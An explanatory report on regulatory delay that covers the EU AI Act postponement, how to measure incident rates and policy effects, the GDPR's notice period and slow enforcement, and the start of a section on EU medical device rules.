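# What happens when regulation is delayed: evidence on deployment speed and incident rates, and forecasts for AI rules

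## What a regulatory delay is and how its effects can be measured

Regulatory delay is the time between a government's decision to impose a rule and the day the rule changes what firms must do. Some of that time is deliberate. Legislators give firms notice so that they can redesign products and train staff, and a new regulator needs months to hire inspectors and write guidance. The rest comes from lawsuits, changes of government, lobbying and unreadiness. Operators of American coal plants spent several years unsure whether a rule on toxic emissions, finished in 2012, would survive, and American restaurant chains waited until 2018 for a calorie-labelling duty that Congress had passed in 2010. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with duties spread over several years. An amendment of July 2026, summarised by the law firm Cooley, postponed firms' duties for high-risk systems, such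 as AI used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Supporters of a regulatory delay usually argue that it saves firms money and brings products out sooner, while opponents argue that people get hurt in the meantime. These claims are measurable in principle, but they are hard to test because "delay" covers several different events, firms start reacting long before any legal date, and the number of reported accidents can go up while the product gets safer.

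### Four events under one name

Lawyers distinguish the date a law enters into force from its application date, when a duty in it starts to bind. The enforcement date, when a regulator can start, or does start, penalising breaches, may be later still. Delays can occur at each of these points.

Suppose a country's Delivery Robot Act enters into force in January 2030 and requires a safety certificate for every robot. From the outset, the Act applies this duty to heavy robots from January 2031 and to light ones from January 2033, which is a phase-in. In late 2030, after complaints from manufacturers, the legislature moves the date for heavy robots to January 2032. This is a postponement, because it changes a date already fixed in law. The duty takes effect for heavy robots in January 2032, but the regulator is still hiring and imposes no fines until 2033, so enforcement begins a year after the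 duty applies. Meanwhile, manufacturers who want to comply face an unfinished technical standard for testing brakes and a fourteen-month queue at the only laboratory licensed to certify robots. The missing standard and the shortage of certifiers cause a fourth kind of delay, which is not set out in any statute.

These gaps affect firms differently. A phase-in announced from the start gives firms a date to plan around. A postponement disrupts plans, puts firms that prepared on time at a disadvantage, and gives every firm a reason to wonder whether the new date will hold. When enforcement is late, the duty still applies, and a court or a large customer may hold a firm to it even if the regulator does nothing. A shortage of certifiers can slow deployment directly, because a careful firm has to keep a finished product off the market if the duty is in force and nobody can issue the certificate.

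One delay often causes another. EU product law relies on harmonised standards (European technical standards; a product that meets one is presumed to comply with the law) and on notified bodies, the private organisations that governments authorise to certify products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, attributes the AI Act's difficulties largely to late standards and the slow designation of national authorities. The Commission responded by proposing a postponement.

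Postponements can also come very late. The US Food and Drug Administration announced on 1 May 2017 that restaurant chains would have until 7 May 2018 to list calories on their menus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nutrition Labeling of Restaurant Menu and Vending Machine Items*. The consumer group CSPI (2022) notes that the formal notice appeared on 4 May, one day before the requirement was due to take effect. By then most chains had presumably printed their menus.

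Many laws include grandfathering, which lets products on the market before a certain date stay there without meeting the new rule. This greatly affects how much harm a delay does. If the Delivery Robot Act exempts every heavy robot sold before the duty applies, moving the date from 2031 to 2032 adds a year's sales to the exempt stock. If the robots last eight years, uncertified ones will remain on the pavement until 2039. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to sell as many as they can in December 2031.

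### Three predictions about what firms do

The simplest prediction is that delay speeds deployment (how soon and how widely firms put a product into use) because it removes regulatory costs. Some of the best figures on those costs come from medical devices. According to *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the first firm to enter with a new kind of device spends 34 percent longer in regulatory approval than the firms that follow it, a difference of 7.2 months. Those extra months cost more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Research by the economist Parker Rogers, summarised in a Cato Institute brief, found that lighter approval rules can speed up innovation and also make devices safer. If the pattern holds across 2,500 types of medium-risk device, the benefits forgone could reach $55 billion a year.

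Those results concern the ongoing cost of a requirement, but a delay removes that cost only temporarily. A firm whose product will still be on sale when the rule takes effect saves little more than the interest on money it must spend anyway. So the cost argument should be strongest for short-lived products and where grandfathering permanently exempts products released during the delay.

Delay could instead slow deployment by prolonging uncertainty. If an investment is hard to reverse and the rules may change, companies have a reason to wait. Dorsey (2017) tested this with a natural experiment in *Waiting on the Courts*. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a stricter cap-and-trade scheme for sulphur dioxide from power plants in the eastern states, due to start in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas sued, arguing that they did not belong in it, and the court did not decide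 until December 2008. Plants in those three states installed fewer scrubbers (expensive equipment that strips sulphur from exhaust gas) than plants elsewhere in the scheme. They bought permits or burned cleaner coal, both easy to reverse, and cut their emission rates by less. After the court ruled against Florida and Texas, plants there became relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey estimates that the uncertainty added $252 million in costs.

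Prolonged uncertainty about a rule can affect firms differently, though, keeping more profitable ones in the market and driving less profitable ones out. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a coal plant that expects $150 million in profit if it stays open. A new rule would force it to spend $200 million on equipment, and there is a 50 percent chance that the Supreme Court upholds the rule. If the plant must decide before the ruling, its expected profit is 150 − 0.5 × 200 = $50 million, so it stays open. If the ruling comes first, the plant closes only if the rule is upheld. The same is true of a plant that expects only $50 million in profit, but if that plant must decide before the ruling, its expected profit is 50 − 100 = −$50 million, so it closes for certain.

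Many real plants were near the margin between closing and staying open. In the three researchers' model of the 2012 air toxics rule, resolving the uncertainty immediately would have raised profits by $1.39 billion, but also kept more plants open and added $652 million to $1.776 billion in pollution costs. Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022), in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, describe the wider literature on how firms respond to regulatory uncertainty as mixed, and this trade-off may be one reason.

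How a legislature writes the delay also matters, because a fixed end date leaves firms much less to guess about. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Act would have let it start the high-risk duties early, six or twelve months after deciding that standards or guidance were ready. CADE, in *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, called this a moving target for businesses.

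The third prediction is that delay changes little, because firms act on what they expect. Britain's sugar levy is an example of anticipation, meaning a change in behaviour before a rule applies. The government announced the levy in March 2016 and started it in April 2018, charging manufacturers on drinks with 5 grams or more of sugar per 100 millilitres. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) tracked supermarket drinks from before the announcement until after the levy began, in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. Before the announcement, 51.7 percent of the drinks that could fall under the levy were over the threshold. Fifty days before the levy began, the share was 19.5 percentage points below its earlier trend, and by February 2019 it was 33.8 points below.

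Menu labeling in the United States shows a similar pattern. *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald's restaurant menus* reports that McDonald's began posting calories in September 2012, years before it had to. According to *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, 71 of the 90 large chains audited between May and November 2017, just after the last-minute postponement, had labels in at least some regions.

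Neither case quite proves that a delay is harmless. The chains had probably paid for their labels before the date moved, so the postponement came too late to save them much. The sugar data are harder to reconcile with the prediction, because almost nothing had changed fifty days after the announcement and the rapid fall came close to the start date. If the government had postponed that date by two years, manufacturers might well have delayed their new recipes too.

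Each prediction implies a different pattern over time. If lower costs dominate, launches should rise soon after a postponement and bunch up before the new date. If uncertainty dominates, launches should dip until someone settles the question, much as scrubber installations followed the court's ruling on Florida and Texas. If firms had already adapted, launches should stay on their existing trend through the announcement. The total number of products launched during the delay isn't enough to distinguish these patterns.

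Regulators themselves may want a delay because they could learn from it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling up a technology and observing the results, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time at a fixed scale, as when a side effect takes years to appear. In its model, the technology may be good or bad, and a firm chooses how far to scale it, which nobody can reverse. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Among the policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon midway.

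The model supports something close to the opposite of wait-and-see regulation, because in it a cap keeps the technology small while society waits. When a legislature postpones a safety duty, the technology keeps spreading. The regulator can still learn by doing, but the resulting harm may be hard to undo.

Testing rules also produce knowledge. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared EU and US rules for medical devices and found signs that the stricter US requirements led to valuable learning, although testing can also raise entry costs and delay products. Postponing a testing requirement therefore postpones some of the evidence that was supposed to justify the delay. The case for delaying rules in order to learn is strongest when firms have to report incidents from the start and the other duties come later.

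### Why reports can rise while harm falls

Regulators rarely see incidents directly. They see reports, and the number of reports is a product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of use in which something could go wrong, such as miles driven or systems in service. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of incidents that reach a regulator or a public database.

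Suppose delivery robots make 10 million trips in 2031 and hit pedestrians 20 times per million trips, causing 200 collisions. Operators report one in ten, so the regulator receives 20 reports. A reporting requirement takes effect in January 2032. That year, the robots make 12 million trips, the collision rate falls to 15 per million, and operators report one in three of the 180 collisions. The regulator receives 60 reports, three times as many as the year before, although the risk per trip has fallen by a quarter. Dividing reports by trips gives 2 per million in 2031 and 5 per million in 2032, which wrongly suggests that the robots have become two and a half times as dangerous.

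Suppose instead that the duty is postponed, the collision rate stays at 20 per million trips, and operators go on reporting one collision in ten. The 12 million trips of 2032 then produce 240 collisions and 24 reports, which is a third more collisions and fewer than half as many reports as in the year under the duty. A delay can therefore look safe because operators report a smaller share of their collisions.

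Calculating the incident rate requires knowing both exposure and the reporting rate, and researchers usually have incomplete data on each. Dividing reports by exposure gives a minimum incident rate, as long as nobody files the same incident twice. Deaths and other events that are hard to hide are nearly always reported, whether or not reporting is required, so they are often better for comparing periods before and after a rule takes effect. For AI systems, the reporting rate depends on several steps, from someone noticing a failure to someone filing a report.

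### Comparing places that start at different times

Even a perfectly measured incident rate moves for reasons unrelated to the rule. Robots get better brakes anyway. Researchers therefore look for a staggered rollout, in which the same kind of rule reaches different places at different times, and use the places still waiting as a gauge of what would have happened without it. The method is called difference-in-differences. Here are two invented regions, with every collision counted:

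| Collisions per million trips | 2031 (no rule) | 2032 (rule in North only) | 2033 (rule in both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| South | 24 | 22 | 17 |

Between 2031 and 2032 the collision rate fell from 20 to 15 per million trips in North and from 24 to 22 in South. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between those changes, (15 − 20) − (22 − 24) = −3, or three fewer collisions per million trips in North. If the rule would have worked equally well in South, the delay there added about three collisions per million trips in 2032.

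*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that this subtraction works only if the two regions' rates would have changed by the same amount without the rule (parallel trends). The rates may start at different levels, as they do here. The rule must also have no effect before it starts, and one region's rule must not affect the other's collisions.

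The 2033 column illustrates an error that many researchers made for years. South now has the rule, but the usual regression, two-way fixed effects, partly compares its change with that of North, which already had the rule. Suppose collisions would have fallen by 2 a year in both regions without the rule, the rule's reduction in North has grown from 3 to 8 as operators adapted, and the reduction in South is 3 in its first year. The comparison for 2033 is then (17 − 22) − (8 − 15) = +2, as though the rule had caused collisions. With regions of equal size, the regression averages this with the valid estimate of −3 and returns −0.5. The true average effect over the three region-years under the rule is −4.7.

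Roth and colleagues call comparisons with places that already have the rule "forbidden", and the newer methods they survey use only places still without it. In this example, those methods could not be used to estimate the rule's effect in 2033, because every region has the rule by then.

Two studies have checked how often newer difference-in-differences methods change published results. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. The sign flipped in 14.9 percent of comparisons with one newer method and 12.0 percent with another, but the sign flipped and the difference was statistically significant in only 3.9 and 2.8 percent. Hull concludes that the problem may be less serious in practice than in theory. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings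 in Business Research?*, followed the same protocol for two business journals and found flips in 25.1 and 18.0 percent of comparisons. Those figures come from about 30 papers, so one paper can shift them considerably. The disagreements cluster in a few papers and in certain designs, such as those where every unit eventually gets the treatment. Studies of how firms respond to regulation are probably more like Proserpio's sample than Hull's, which is a reason for care with older estimates that have no permanently untreated group.

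Sometimes there is no unaffected place to use as a comparison, because a postponement across the whole EU applies in every member state on the same day. The sugar levy likewise covered the whole UK, so Scarborough and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and measured the gap between that projection and what happened. They used exempt fruit juices and milk drinks as a check. This approach depends heavily on the earlier trend being a fair guide to what would have happened without the levy.

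### What spoils the comparison

Anticipation is the most common problem in studies of delay, because a delay gives people advance notice of a rule. Comparing British drinks 50 days before the levy with drinks 50 days after it would show a drop of about 11 percentage points, but the drop was 30.7 points when measured against the trend before the announcement. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, found the same problem with US state caps on punitive damages, which appear to increase the supply of doctors. They estimated an increase of 1.1 percent when they ignored anticipation and 1.5 to 2.6 percent when they allowed for it.

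The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Malani and Reif cite landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could stop them from building there. A study that used those months as its baseline would start from an artificially low count and overstate the law's benefit.

Starting the baseline before the announcement helps, but when it is uncertain whether a rule will survive, its legal dates may be a poor guide to what firms believed. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated those beliefs by comparing coal plants under the federal air toxics rule with plants in states that had their own, much more certain standards. They estimated that plants under the federal rule put the chance of enforcement at 100 percent in 2012, 43 percent in 2014 and almost 100 percent in 2015, while the scheduled enforcement date stayed at 2016.

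Spillover between places can also distort the comparison by changing the incident rate in the place without the rule. If a manufacturer fits North's better brakes to every robot it sells, South improves too. If that accounts for all of South's fall of 2 in 2032, the true effect in North is −5, and the standard calculation understates it. If operators instead send their worst robots to South, South's rate rises and the rule looks better than it is. Spillover may have affected the sugar study too, where the share of exempt drinks with that much sugar ended 7.9 points below its trend. Scarborough and colleagues saw little evidence that the levy was responsible, though they accept that manufacturers may have adjusted exempt drinks as well. The levy's estimated effect is 33.8 points without subtracting the 7.9 and about 26 points after subtracting it.

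Governments also do not choose start dates for their rules at random. A region may regulate first because collisions there are climbing, or because it has a capable regulator and cautious firms. In either case, its collision rate might have diverged from its neighbour's even without the rule. Researchers usually check whether trends were already diverging before the rule, but Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often miss real differences. Malani and Reif point out that an earlier divergence may reflect either anticipation of the rule or a government reacting to events, and they offer no test that cleanly separates the two.

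Dorsey's checks are more persuasive than most. The three states that sued had made much the same choices as the others under earlier pollution rules, and the result held among companies that owned plants both in those states and elsewhere in the scheme. But even a sound estimate for early adopters is likely to overstate what the same rule will achieve among latecomers, because places that regulate early are probably better at enforcement than places that had to be pushed.

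## The GDPR: two years' notice, then slow enforcement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on how organisations may collect, store and share information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply to everyone on 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. Its broad definition of personal data includes the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a browser. Firms need a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of the data. They must collect no more than they need, let people see, correct and erase their records, and tell a regulator within 72 hours about any breach that may put people at risk. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover,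 whichever is higher.

The GDPR's start date never moved, so firms had the long, certain notice that critics of postponement usually ask for. But enforcement came late, with nearly all the large fines dating from 2021 or after. For several years the duties applied, and regulators penalized few firms for ignoring them.

### What firms did with the notice

Many organisations did little until the last few months before the GDPR took effect. *Are we there yet?* (Sirur, Nurse and Webb, 2018) collects surveys that law firms, universities and software companies ran before then. In a British survey from 2017, 38 percent of businesses and 44 percent of charities were aware of the GDPR. In a 2018 survey covering the EU, Britain and the US, a fifth of organisations considered themselves fully compliant and about 27 percent had not started. Large companies spent heavily, but more readily on staff than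 on technology. In a law firm's survey, 40 percent of large British listed companies had each set aside more than £200,000 for new permanent staff, while only one in ten of the British and American firms had bought new technology.

Firms in online advertising, which had the most to change, seem to have started later still. In *How companies prepared for GDPR* (2018), the trade publication Digiday reports two small polls it ran. Of 29 executives polled online in May 2018, 52 percent said their company held its first GDPR meeting that year. At an event in London, half of 22 companies expected to comply on time and 36 percent were unsure. One vendor had reportedly spent £8 million and still did not know whether it complied.

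Each of these numbers deserves little weight on its own. Digiday's percentages come from 15 executives and 11 companies, all drawn from its own subscribers and event guests. Some of the larger surveys came from firms that sell compliance services and gain from alarming their clients. Almost all of the surveys asked people to grade their own compliance with a law whose meaning was still unclear. The privacy profession's association, IAPP (2019), pooled 12 surveys from September 2016 to July 2018, but pooling cannot correct an error that the surveys share.

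Sirur and colleagues interviewed 12 people, 11 of whom had worked directly on compliance. Respondents from large organisations, and from small ones that specialised in security, found compliance arduous but manageable. Those from other small firms struggled to work out what the law required. The researchers recruited partly through professional contacts, so the sample probably leans towards the well prepared.

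Attention to the GDPR can also be measured without relying on self-assessment. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked Google searches for "GDPR", comments on app developers' forums and edits to the English Wikipedia article. All three rose slightly from 2016 onwards, then jumped in the quarter when the law took effect. Firms had two years to prepare, but most of their attention seems to have come near the end.

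### Websites: a sharp cut that faded

The best evidence of what firms did comes from websites. When a page loads, the browser also contacts the outside companies that supply the site's advertising, videos or visitor statistics, and outsiders can record these contacts. Many of these vendors receive an identifier for the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world, about 27,000 after removing duplicates. They loaded each homepage 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, through a connection that made the browser appear to be in France.

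The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15 percent. Three quarters of that fall happened between the scans of 23–24 May and 25–28 May. Outside data show vendor numbers steady or rising over the preceding months, so there is little sign that sites had cut vendors earlier. Publishers mostly waited for the deadline itself, whereas British drinks manufacturers had at least acted in the weeks before the sugar levy took effect. Another year's notice would probably just have delayed the last-minute rush to May 2019.

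By the end of 2018 the average was back to where it had started, although the recovery was uneven:

| Type of vendor | Average per site before | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% |
| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +22.9% | +123.6% |

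The full recovery overstates how far the effect wore off, because vendor use had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline. Had it kept growing at that pace, the average would have reached about 15 by December, so the remaining gap was perhaps 3 percent. Johnson and colleagues could not measure this gap precisely because spillover again left them without a clean comparison group. Foreign sites that attract European visitors also fall under the law, and Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues found similar changes even on sites with audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR does not bind. The estimate for the first week is credible because nothing else plausibly explains such a sudden drop, but the December figures also reflect everything else that happened that year.

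Sites also tended to keep the biggest vendors. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. A standard index of market concentration rose by 17 percent in the first week. That increase faded along with the cuts, except in advertising, which was still 6.3 percent more concentrated at the end of the year.

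### Apps and start-ups

The damage to the app market appeared to be much greater. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps in late 2017, and that number fell by about a third over the following year. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. After the GDPR began to apply, 47.2 percent fewer new apps appeared each quarter than before.

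Their model predicts that app exits and entry should change at different times. A developer loses nothing by leaving an existing app in the store until the law applies, so exits should bunch at the deadline. Someone deciding whether to build a new app will consider the future costs, so entry should fall earlier. The data fit both predictions, and entry was already declining before May 2018.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then made its first large removal of old apps in ten years. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed abandoned apps, and the number of apps in its store held steady between the first and second quarters of 2018.

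The objection that Google's own removal of apps, rather than the GDPR, explains the exits is strong. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policing of privacy violations and found the timing wrong, but that argument does not apply to its removal of outdated apps. In the year after the deadline, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, against 37.7 to 50 percent in six countries including Japan, India and Israel. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law's influence reached everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern. Apps asking for privacy-sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to exit within a quarter (29.7 percent against 15.6), which is stronger evidence for the GDPR's effect, although Google had also been removing apps that requested such data without a privacy policy. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about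 3.3 percent of usage.

The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because entry also halved on Apple's store by late 2018. The fall began around the middle of 2017, though, and either a maturing market or developers anticipating the law could have produced that pattern. The GDPR certainly caused some of it. In the researchers' October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had built. The sample did not include developers who had left the business. The paper's estimate that the GDPR would cut consumers' benefit from apps by 32 percent in the long run assumes that the law caused the entire fall in entry, so it is best read as an upper limit.

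Investors reacted at about the same time as websites. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture funding in the EU and the US before and after May 2018. Relative to American start-ups, European ones closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, adds the rest of the world as a comparison and finds considerably smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and the date it took effect. The losses fell most heavily on young, data-related and consumer-facing ventures. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors in particular pulled back from the EU.

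It is a little surprising that investors responded so weakly to a law with a fixed date. Perhaps they could not estimate its cost until they saw firms trying to comply. Spillover probably inflates the result too, because any money that investors moved from European start-ups to American ones counts twice in the gap between the two groups. None of these papers can show how much of the lost activity a later date would have saved, but they suggest that most of it would have continued until the new date came close. Companies have since blamed the GDPR for delays in releasing AI models in Europe.

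### Breach reports and the 72-hour rule

Before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, most organisations in most EU countries had no general duty to tell a regulator about a data breach. Reports to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office quadrupled in the months around that date, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). As with the delivery robots, the whole increase could come from organisations reporting a larger share of their breaches. The earlier share is unknown because the only count from before the duty is of voluntary reports.

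The new total may also include many unnecessary reports. Firms have three days to report, often before they understand what happened, and they can be fined for not reporting but face little risk in reporting unnecessarily. The jump is therefore good evidence that the duty changed reporting, but almost no evidence about security.

The same problem affects the more recent figures. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), an annual compilation of figures from national authorities, puts the average at 443 notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up 22 percent from 363. The law firm is unsure why, but mentions more cyberattacks, press attention and newer EU laws with their own notification duties. Some countries publish nothing, and others gave figures for only part of the year, which DLA Piper scaled up. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the duty to breaches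 that pose a high risk to individuals and extending the deadline to 96 hours. If that becomes law, the count will probably fall sharply even if hackers succeed just as often.

American states provide a better test of whether requiring firms to tell customers about breaches reduces harm, because they passed such laws in different years. Victims of identity theft also complain to the Federal Trade Commission whether or not any firm has disclosed a breach. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) applied a difference-in-differences design to those complaints from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

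The paper attributes up to 35 percent of known identity theft to corporate breaches, so the fall is at most about 2 percent of all identity theft. Losses from identity theft came to $56 billion in 2005. If losses shrink in proportion, a year without such laws anywhere in the country would cost a little over $1 billion, much more than the price of posting letters.

The estimate could be too low because customers who receive a breach letter are more likely to check their accounts and complain, which adds complaints in the states that have a law. The estimate also predates the newer difference-in-differences methods, so it may be biased in either direction. Aniket Kesari's more recent study, presented in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, applies one of those methods to complaints since 2000. It also accounts for differences among the laws. Some require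 firms to notify a regulator as well as customers, some let victims sue, and they set different thresholds for when a breach counts.

It is also unclear why breach disclosure laws would work. In theory, firms that must disclose breaches invest in security to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, and customers who know about a breach can freeze their credit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) tests the reputational part of this theory and describes the effectiveness of disclosure laws as far from settled. The GDPR requires firms to notify the regulator within 72 hours, but they must tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high, so its effect on identity theft could well be smaller than that of the American laws.

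### From a handful of fines to billions of euros

Regulators issued few fines in the first year. Daigle and Khan, in a paper for the US International Trade Commission, count more than $500 million in fines over the first 21 months and describe authorities as much more aggressive after that quiet start. The main exception was the French authority's €50 million fine on Google in early 2019, for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data and to get proper consent for personalised advertising. Taylor (2019), in *Adaption and (little) enforcement*, notes that Google took in close to $140 billion in 2018. The law allowed a fine of more than $5 billion on that turnover, so the actual fine was about 1 percent of the maximum. Carolyn Jameson, who had recently left as chief legal officer of the travel site Skyscanner, told Taylor that she had seen no significant enforcement so far.

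Regulators took longer to act on websites' use of cookies. According to Johnson and colleagues, the first fines came in December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

The sums then grew quickly. A tracker run by the law firm CMS, which Janßen and colleagues cite, listed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion by April 2022. By January 2026 DLA Piper's total stood at €7.1 billion. The two counts use somewhat different methods, but together they imply that more than three quarters of the total came after the law's first four years. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. The largest fine so far is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the US. Ireland also fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 over data transfers to China.

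The official total of GDPR fines for 2025 was €1,145,760,374, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site citing the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate. Ireland imposed 46 percent of that amount, nearly all of it in the TikTok case.

National totals since 2018 differ enormously:

| Country | Fines since May 2018 | What drives the total |
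|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €4.04 billion | Eight of the ten largest fines |
| France | €1.1 billion | Includes some fines under separate e-privacy rules |
| Luxembourg | €747 million | Almost entirely the Amazon fine |
| United Kingdom | about £65 million | Few large cases |

The first three figures come from DLA Piper and the last from Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* (2026). Ireland, France and Luxembourg together account for about 83 percent of the European total.

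Much of this reflects where firms are based rather than how strictly each authority enforces the law. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country of a firm's main European establishment takes the lead, and many American technology companies chose Ireland or Luxembourg. This created a bottleneck, because a few offices had to handle the largest cases for the whole EU. In a 2020 EDPB survey, 21 of 30 authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technical resources. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the EDPB's secretariat, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that she would advise her 2018 self to ask for a larger staff budget from the start.

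Fines may also never be paid. Some firms have won appeals, and Amazon lost its first appeal only in March 2025, almost four years after it was fined. Several authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but it has no presence in the EU and collecting the fines remains difficult.

### Whether late fines weakened compliance

Websites' behaviour suggests that they lowered their estimate of the chance of enforcement. They cut vendors in May 2018, before any regulator had fined a website over them, so the threat of a fine must have been enough. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more than sites with a large share, perhaps because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue and a small European business was not worth the risk. Then the fines did not arrive, and sites added vendors again. The owners of American coal plants had likewise lowered their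 estimate of the chance of enforcement between 2012 and 2014, although the date in the rule did not change.

Compliance was weak in other ways too. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that most sites that asked for consent made it easy to agree and put refusal behind a "More Options" button. The research also showed that many sites contacted vendors before the visitor had answered, which Irish and Dutch regulators found was still pervasive in 2019. With no precedent to follow, the industry set its own norms.

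Data on website visits offer weaker support for the same conclusion. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) tracks 6,387 websites in 13 countries from 11 months before the application date to 19 months after it, and compares visits covered by the law with visits by non-Europeans to non-European sites. The losses were concentrated among smaller sites and entertainment sites, and they kept growing during the first wave of enforcement rather than clustering around the application date. Sites may have begun to take consent more seriously once regulators acted, which put off some visitors, or users may have grown tired of pop-ups.

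The rebound in vendors has other possible causes. Sites added vendors after installing consent tools, which would make the return lawful, but this explains less than 2 percent of it. Ordinary industry growth explains a further, unknown share. Among the large categories, advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, stayed furthest below their earlier level, so regulators' attention may have had some effect even without fines.

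Defenders of the slow start reply that guidance had to come first. The GDPR requires "appropriate" safeguards and leaves firms to judge what those are. The security executives whom Sirur and colleagues interviewed liked that flexibility, but smaller firms found it unclear. Britain's regulator was slow to publish its guidelines, and the online advertising industry's consent framework appeared on 25 April 2018, one month before the deadline. The EDPB did not clarify which foreign firms count as "targeting" Europeans until November 2018. The authorities were also adjusting to new powers. Vereecken recalls that compliance work was most intense during early implementation and the years just after it. Heavy fines in 2018 would have punished some firms for misjudging requirements that were still unclear.

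The guidance argument is a fair defence of the first year, especially for small firms, but it is much weaker for cookies. European regulators had advised websites to obtain consent as early as 2012, and they repeatedly criticised the industry's practices in 2019 and 2020 before anyone paid a fine for them. The argument is also partly a criticism of how regulators used the notice period. They had the same two years as the firms, and if they had published the main guidelines by mid-2017, firms would have had a year to act on them and much less of an excuse in 2018.

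## EU medical device rules: repeated postponement and a shortage of certifiers

The EU kept to its start date for the GDPR but postponed its medical device rules twice, first because of the pandemic and then because the organisations that certify devices, called notified bodies, could not have checked every device in time. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products from wound dressings to pacemakers. A manufacturer can declare that its simplest devices comply, but it needs a certificate from a notified body for anything riskier. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system (how it designs, makes and monitors its products) and, for many riskier devices, the evidence on the product. With the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

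### Why the EU tightened the rules

In 2010 it emerged that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had fraudulently filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade. Its certifier had missed the fraud, and hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants, which carried the CE mark. In the same year DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant worldwide after British registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. The hip was a legal product that had gone on sale with little testing in patients.

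The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in April 2017 to replace laws from the early 1990s. Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025) describe the main changes in *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*. Manufacturers must supply stronger clinical evidence, especially for high-risk devices such as heart implants, and keep collecting it after the devices go on sale. Some devices moved into higher-risk classes. Each device gets a unique identifier so that hospitals and regulators can trace it. Governments vet certifiers, known as notified bodies, more strictly, and all of them had to apply for new designations.

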